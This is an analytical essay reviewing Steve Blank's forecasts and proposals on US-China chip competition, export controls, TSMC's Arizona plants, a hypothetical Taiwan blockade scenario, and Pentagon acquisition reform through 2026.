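Blank wrote in 2020 that Washington would probably ban sales of chipmaking equipment to China next. He was largely right. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, the machinery for making them, and human assistance with that machinery (Collins and Erickson, *Silicon Hegemon*, 2023).

Congress is close to tightening export controls further. On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One of them, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Another would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips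 to China for at least 18 months. None of the three bills had become law as of December 4.

Blank did not foresee how much the controls would depend on allies. He named three equipment makers, all American, but the most important machines are made by ASML, a Dutch company. The Dutch government called the reach of the MATCH Act, a US bill, over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and Chinese state media repeated his remarks (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*).

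The more serious failure is Blank's forecast of China's response. He expected that China might start coercing TSMC if Washington either barred the company from serving more Chinese firms or banned equipment sales to China. Washington has since barred TSMC from serving more Chinese firms and banned some equipment sales. China has denounced the controls, but it has not embargoed TSMC's American sales, nationalized its mainland factories or fired on the ones in Taiwan. Blank could fairly reply that the equipment ban is still incomplete, since ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, and that a tighter law could still change how Beijing responds.

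But Blank also left out several milder options China had. It could buy older machines while they were still for sale and keep developing its own industry. Its companies could smuggle in advanced chips or rent time on them in foreign data centers, which one of the pending bills tries to stop. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled into China. These options gave Beijing little reason to begin the escalating steps Blank described.

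### Arizona and Shanghai in 2026

TSMC's first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024, the year Blank gave. It makes chips on a 4-nanometer process (smaller numbers mean newer generations and no longer measure any part of the chip). City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* reports that the factory's yields, the share of chips that work, are comparable to those in Taiwan. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the factory is making more than 100 million chips for Apple this year.

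TSMC has also expanded the Arizona plan that Blank dismissed, and now puts its investment there at $265 billion, up from $12 billion. The latest $100 billion followed a January 2026 trade deal between the US and Taiwan, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), which reports 12 planned chip and packaging plants. Blank had warned that TSMC picked the American side only "for now," but six years later it is much more committed to that side.

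Most of this is still under construction, however. The second factory should start making 3-nanometer chips in the second half of 2027. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that this date was moved up from 2028. The third factory is due by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date. It also began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only this year. Packaging joins several pieces of silicon and their memory into a finished processor, so an advanced chip made in Phoenix may still have to be packaged elsewhere before anyone can use it.

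TSMC says its campus will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month. Even 90,000 a month would be 1.08 million a year, or about 8 percent of the Taiwanese capacity in Blank's essay. That is a real improvement on 2 percent, but Blank is still right that the United States could not replace Taiwan today. The government's subsidy program never aimed to replace it, according to ChinaTalk's interview *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, whose guests include the program's former chief economist.

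China has advanced too, but more slowly than Blank feared. Its leading foundry, Shanghai-based SMIC, produced a 7-nanometer chip in 2022, about four years behind TSMC, but made it slowly, on older machines and at small scale. Hart says SMIC's best stable process in September 2026 is N+2, also in the 7-nanometer class, and puts it one to two generations behind TSMC. The gap looks like three generations (5, 3 and 2 nanometers), because AMD already sells server processors built on TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Hart's comparison covers only stable processes, so SMIC may have newer ones that it cannot yet run reliably. Still, on this evidence, the equipment controls have slowed China more than the Big Fund has helped it overcome them.

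### A takeover without an attack

China has so far put mainly military and political pressure on Taiwan, and the chip industry is exposed to it along with the rest of the island. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taipei, China surrounded the island with military exercises and commercial ships stayed away. Collins and Erickson used that episode to build a scenario that improves on Blank's.

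They imagine China starting live-fire exercises around Taiwan in May 2027 and demanding that ships and aircraft bound for Taiwan stop at Chinese ports and airports first. Insurers warn shippers to stay away, food and fuel run low, and TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. In August, Chinese state-backed buyers make an offer for 51 percent of the company, and the exercises will end if Taiwan accepts.

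The two authors consider this unlikely, but it makes more sense than blowing up a factory every week, because China would keep what it wants and Washington would have to decide whether to fire first. Blank grouped a blockade with invasion and set both aside, so he missed the possibility of a loose blockade that China could tighten or relax.

Taiwan could make such a purchase harder by giving its government a "golden share", with a veto over any takeover. TSMC's engineers might also refuse to work for the new owners, or work badly on purpose. But the main obstacle, and the one Defense Priorities relies on, is that America and its allies could stop supplying the factories. Collins and Erickson doubt that they would. A ban would shut down their own industries' source of chips, and Beijing could reward the countries that kept trading. The Dutch reaction to the MATCH Act suggests that agreeing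 on a ban would be difficult, although a Chinese takeover would alarm the Dutch government far more than ASML's present sales do.

TSMC's factories in Phoenix, Arizona, would help less after a takeover than in Blank's scenario of a missile strike. A strike on Taiwan would leave them intact and under friendly control, but after a takeover Beijing would control the company that owns them. Collins and Erickson warn that Beijing could also forbid TSMC to invest in advanced plants abroad.

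## What does Blank want the US government to do, and how much has been done?

In early 2021 Blank, Raj Shah and Joe Felter proposed a Civil-Military Alliance. The name reverses the word order of China's military-civil fusion, and unlike China, the US government would use "incentives, not coercion" to get companies to help. Blank and his colleagues wanted the Pentagon to draw on the $150 billion that American venture capitalists were then investing in new companies each year.

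The plan relied mostly on purchasing. Investors see little value in a startup winning a million-dollar military award if a full contract takes three more years of paperwork and the startup could sell to commercial customers now. So each armed service would choose one or two young companies and "buy heavily" from them. Each service's purchasing office would have a deputy who could explain on a whiteboard how private investors make money. The prime contractors would keep their role, but tax write-offs and bidding preferences would push them to buy startups "with billions, not millions."

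The three also wanted to change the 42 research centers that the government funds with $15 billion a year. They wrote that most were no longer at the cutting edge. They did not say in 2021 what the centers should do instead, but Blank later proposed limiting them to work that private companies won't take on, such as nuclear weapons, hypersonics and fundamental research.

Blank's plan to pick one or two winners per service depended on the government judging young companies well. By his own account it lacked that ability, since he wrote a year later that government agencies have limited access to top investment talent and lack the skills to turn technical ideas into businesses.

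### Ten times the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave the semiconductor industry about $52 billion, mostly to build factories, and an investment tax credit. Blank welcomed it as one of the first American industrial policies in 50 years. He wanted a national investment strategy for all the emerging technologies, and told readers to think of "the CHIPS Act times ten". Ten times the CHIPS money would be over $500 billion, not far from the $700 billion he attributed to China's guidance funds. But he probably meant the phrase loosely, since he gave no budget and named no agency to run the strategy.

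He put his hopes in a private fund instead. Gilman Louie, who founded the CIA-backed investment nonprofit In-Q-Tel, had started America's Frontier Fund and planned to raise $1 billion from public and private sources. Ordinary venture capital goes to businesses that can make a profit within ten years, so technologies that may take decades, such as fusion power, run out of money. Louie's fund is a nonprofit and can wait longer, so Blank called its money "patient capital". He thought it was the most promising effort he had seen. But by his own figures, China's funds were 700 times as large, and he conceded that no single fund could match them.

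The government's record as an investor is mixed. The Army opened a venture capital fund in 2002 and closed it in 2022, according to The Washington Times (2023), while In-Q-Tel has lasted more than 20 years and sends observers to the boards of about 300 companies. The contrast fits Blank's view that public investors need people who understand venture investing. But two cases are weak evidence, and In-Q-Tel's survival doesn't show what the CIA got from its companies.

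### The road map for Congress

In April 2023 Blank took his case to Congress, where he expected to meet Mike Gallagher, chair of the House committee on China. He planned to ask for more money for DIU and for the Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon had set up in December 2022 to help technologies get from the laboratory into production. A week later Defense News (2023) published the road map that Blank wrote with Felter and Pete Newell, a former director of the Army's Rapid Equipping Force.

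The authors asked Congress to appoint a commission on reforming the Pentagon, citing as a precedent the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganized the military command. They also wanted to split the Pentagon's research and engineering organization in two. One part would continue as before, and the other would answer to a new Under Secretary of Defense for Commercial Innovation and Private Capital, with DIU and the Office of Strategic Capital as its lead agencies. The Pentagon would split its research budget evenly between traditional and commercial sources, and its production budget evenly between existing manufacturers and new shipyards and drone factories. It would also widen its "national security innovation base" to include allies and buy commercial technology from them.

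Neither this article nor the longer version that Blank and colleagues posted on his blog explains why the share should be half. Congress can check an equal split, and a reluctant department can't easily evade it. But some weapons have no commercial supplier. Blank himself said in 2025 that no startup was building an aircraft carrier, and that it would be "inane" to depend on startups for everything.

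The authors also expected private capital to add hundreds of billions of dollars from outside the defense budget. This is too hopeful. Private money can pay for a risky prototype, but the government still has to buy the finished product, because investors want a return and the Pentagon is often the main customer. CNAS (2026) argues that defense technology can last as a venture investment only if government demand survives changes of administration and budget cycles, and notes that venture funds typically have ten years to deliver returns.

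### Who would coordinate the whole government?

Blank asks for a strategy that covers the whole government, but nearly all the bodies he proposes sit in the Pentagon. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, visited his Stanford center about six months after it opened. In *Here's What Happened When Deputy Secretary of Defense Dr. Kathleen Hicks visited*, Blank complained that the country lacked "an integrated strategy at the highest level". He proposed military contracts worth more than $100 million, weapons purchases that take 18 months or less, and tax breaks for investors. A year or so later, the road map gave a reorganized Pentagon the job of creating "a national industrial policy". In the summer of 2023, Blank told Semafor that the government needed a "civilian structure" to pair the Pentagon with startups and venture capital, especially in shipbuilding, but he did not describe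 it further.

Blank came closest to proposing a White House body in November 2024. In *How to Fix a Broken Defense Department to Beat China and Russia* (Blank, 2024), he urged the incoming Trump administration to create an Office of Rapid Development and Deployment. He modeled it on the Office of Scientific Research and Development, through which Vannevar Bush's civilian scientists developed radar and other weapons in the Second World War. Roosevelt had put that office's predecessor in the Executive Office of the President. Blank wanted the new office's head to be a trusted adviser to Donald Trump, but he never said where in the government the office would be.

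The office would place staff with the military's regional commands, find out what they needed, and order prototypes from private companies in fields such as AI, drones and space. It could choose the best and fastest solution over the cheapest and guarantee the winner a production contract. The armed services would keep responsibility for ships and aircraft that need decades of support. The office would develop weapons and have a powerful backer, but it would have no say over chip subsidies, export controls or university grants, all of which a national technology strategy has to cover.

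In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed something broader, a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House under the vice president. Congress had created the commission, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Louie was a member. The council would bring together the departments that deal with security, the economy and science, and draw up a national technology strategy for them to carry out. CNAS published its own outline of such a strategy that year, combining investment at home with protection of sensitive technology and cooperation with allies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, proposed a new federal agency for advanced industry and technology.

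Blank's broad view of national power favors the council, since an under secretary of defense can't direct most of the instruments of that power. But a council that doesn't control budgets might produce little more than documents, while the Pentagon has money to spend and a reason to hurry. Blank has never explained how the Pentagon bodies he wants would lead to a strategy for the rest of the government.

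As of December 2026, the United States does not appear to have a single technology strategy or a council of this kind. It has separate policies for separate problems: the CHIPS Act for semiconductor factories, export controls to limit China's access to chips, and a new system for buying weapons.

### DIU and Replicator

The Pentagon acted on part of the road map in 2023. DIU, which had worked inside the research and engineering organization on a $35 million budget, began reporting to the secretary of defense. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DIU's work. Hicks then announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of drones cheap enough to lose ("attritable") within 18 to 24 months. In *The Department of Defense Is Getting Its Innovation Act Together*, Blank praised both moves and wrote, "The DoD has woken up." But he warned that the services had no procurement budget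 for Replicator and would have to shift money from other programs.

Replicator missed its target of delivering thousands of drones by August 2025. T.S. Allen, who had directed the program at DIU, said his team helped supply "hundreds of drones" before he left that summer, with "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that only hundreds seemed to have arrived by the deadline.

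Responsible Statecraft, a magazine whose publisher favors military restraint, relayed the Wall Street Journal's findings on what went wrong. Some of the systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or took too long to build in quantity. Officials had selected some that were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones as a swarm. It told The Washington Times that by November 2025 it had moved the whole program from DIU to a new group under Special Operations Command.

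Replicator's supporters say its more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys, which is harder to check than whether it delivered a set number of drones by a set date. Still, delivering hundreds of drones in under two years is quick for a department whose major weapons, by Blank's count, take 9 to 26 years to reach the troops, even if a small drone is much easier to build than a fighter jet. DIU seems to have shown that it could move fast, but it had more trouble choosing products that were ready.

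### The 2025 reform and Blank's second thoughts

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth announced a much larger change at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War. Separate offices had set each weapon's requirements, tested it, bought it and maintained it. Under the new system, a "portfolio acquisition executive" takes charge of a group of related programs. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* authorizes these executives to move money and adjust a system's features so that it arrives on time and under budget. Buyers are to look first for a commercial product, then for one they can modify, and to order a custom design only if neither will do.

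Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, called this a "top-to-bottom transformation" that should worry both China and the prime contractors. He told The Cipher Brief that the announcement was "mind blowing" and had "very few holes", though he predicted six months to a year of chaos. He also said it would be a mistake to credit him in particular for the changes, because reformers had been asking for the same things for ten years.

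In January, Blank (2026) still called the new portfolios "a great start" in *Making the wrong things go faster at the Department of War*. Many of the portfolio executives now hold monthly reviews, as private investors do, to decide which programs should get more money and which should stop. Blank worries, however, that they will look only at whether a prototype works and whether troops want it, because a product can pass both tests and still solve the wrong problem.

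Blank would add a stage at the beginning that applies the Lean Startup method, with soldiers as the customers. Someone would describe each problem in ten lines, covering why nobody can solve it today, what a solution would take, and who would pay for it and deploy it. Officials would then merge duplicates and ask whether any problem was a symptom of a larger one. They would define the smallest product worth deploying only after finishing these steps.

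Blank predicts that the new system will rush some programs by mistake. He doesn't name any that it has already rushed, but Replicator's unfinished drones are the sort of thing he has in mind. His advice has also improved since 2021 and 2023, when he concentrated on who should get the money and wrote little about how officials would know what to buy.

The reform follows Blank's preference for commercial products more closely than it follows the organization chart he proposed. He wanted a new under secretary to run a separate commercial organization, but the existing under secretary for acquisition and sustainment published the strategy, and the offices that already buy weapons are carrying out the changes. DIU no longer runs Replicator. Blank believes a new Economic Defense Unit has taken over the Office of Strategic Capital and will invest in critical minerals, batteries and drone motors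 so that the United States can do without Chinese suppliers. He approves of this plan, which is closer to industrial policy than anything else in the reform, though the unit is still part of the Pentagon.

### Allies and the kill switch

The 2023 road map treated allies as a source of technology, but in October 2026 Blank warned that they might stop buying American technology. He had thought European fears of a "kill switch", which would let Americans disconnect the systems they sell, were "a paranoid fantasy" until the restrictions on Starshield in Ukraine. He now expects European countries to find or build substitutes, and thinks this could cost American companies tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. AI makes substitutes easier to build by cutting the cost of writing software. Blank believes most nations could now recreate the products of Microsoft, Oracle, Palantir or Anduril,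 though not low-cost access to space.

The revenue figure is a guess, and copying a company's software does not reproduce its drones or support staff. Europe had also started before the Starshield episode. Chavez (2026) reports in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said in June 2026 that she wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The restrictions in Ukraine probably strengthened an existing policy.

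Blank's strategy needs allies as customers as well as suppliers. If Europe built more of its own technology, American startups would have a smaller market, and the Pentagon would have to cover more of the cost of keeping them in business. European forces would also be less willing to depend on American systems in a war over Taiwan or elsewhere. Europe could still sell to the Pentagon, though, and might even be a stronger military partner.

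He advises American founders to have an answer to "who holds the switch" before their first meeting with a European government. They can't answer convincingly while Washington has no rules on the subject. Chavez thinks the United States cannot promise never to cut off allies' access to its AI, but can set clear rules and eventually put them into law. In *Why the United States Needs Europe in Order to Win the Technology Race*, Bosticco (2026) argues for giving allies a stake in building new technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

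The episode also shows a problem with buying from the companies Blank admires, since an owner can cut off an ally. Blank's proposals contain no rule about when an owner may do so. In an interview with CyberWire (2024), he contrasted SpaceX, where Elon Musk could simply announce "Here's what we're doing," with a Pentagon that has to deal with Congress, the service secretaries and the prime contractors. Two months later he put Musk first on his list of people who could run the Office of Rapid Development and Deployment.

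### Who stands to gain?

Blank has money and friendships at stake in these proposals. According to Semafor, he advises startups including Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, and invests in the fund Shield Capital. Both would benefit if the Pentagon moved half its budget toward new suppliers. His 2024 essay named Anduril among the companies that had "proven" their speed. The five people he thought could run the new office include Anduril co-founder Trae Stephens and Shield Capital partners Raj Shah and Mike Brown. The author note at the end of the essay mentions only Stanford.

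Blank has been more open about his ties elsewhere. When he praised America's Frontier Fund, he told readers that he had known Louie for decades. In his 2026 post *Subterranean Warfare*, he called for a Pentagon manager for underground warfare who would report to the deputy secretary, and listed Anduril as a possible supplier. He disclosed that he had invested in companies in the field after first writing about it.

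These interests don't make him wrong, and his January criticism of officials who begin with "I need drones" could reduce drone makers' sales. But readers can reasonably want evidence from someone else for his claim that startups have already proved themselves, and the evidence from Replicator is mixed.

Other critics object to the model itself. Elsa Kania, whose research on military-civil fusion undercuts much of Blank's account of it, warns against copying China's approach. Blank's emphasis on incentives partly addresses this concern, since no American company would have to take part. But coercion is only one danger of the Chinese system. Blank also wants the government to create "national champions", companies it favors over their rivals, by picking winners early. A service that commits to one or two startups would skip the kind of competition that made China's electric carmakers strong.

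The historian Susannah Glickman argued in 2025 that defense technology firms undermine the industrial policy they call for. Blank's own predictions lend her some support. In 2023 he called the prime contractors and their lobbyists "saboteurs" of reform. In 2025 he told The Cipher Brief that Congress was "coin operated", and that the new buying rules could outlast this administration because venture capital and private equity now had at least as much money for lobbying as the primes. Rules that survive this way will tend to favor the industries with the most money for lobbying, which are unlikely to include fusion and other technologies that need decades of investment.
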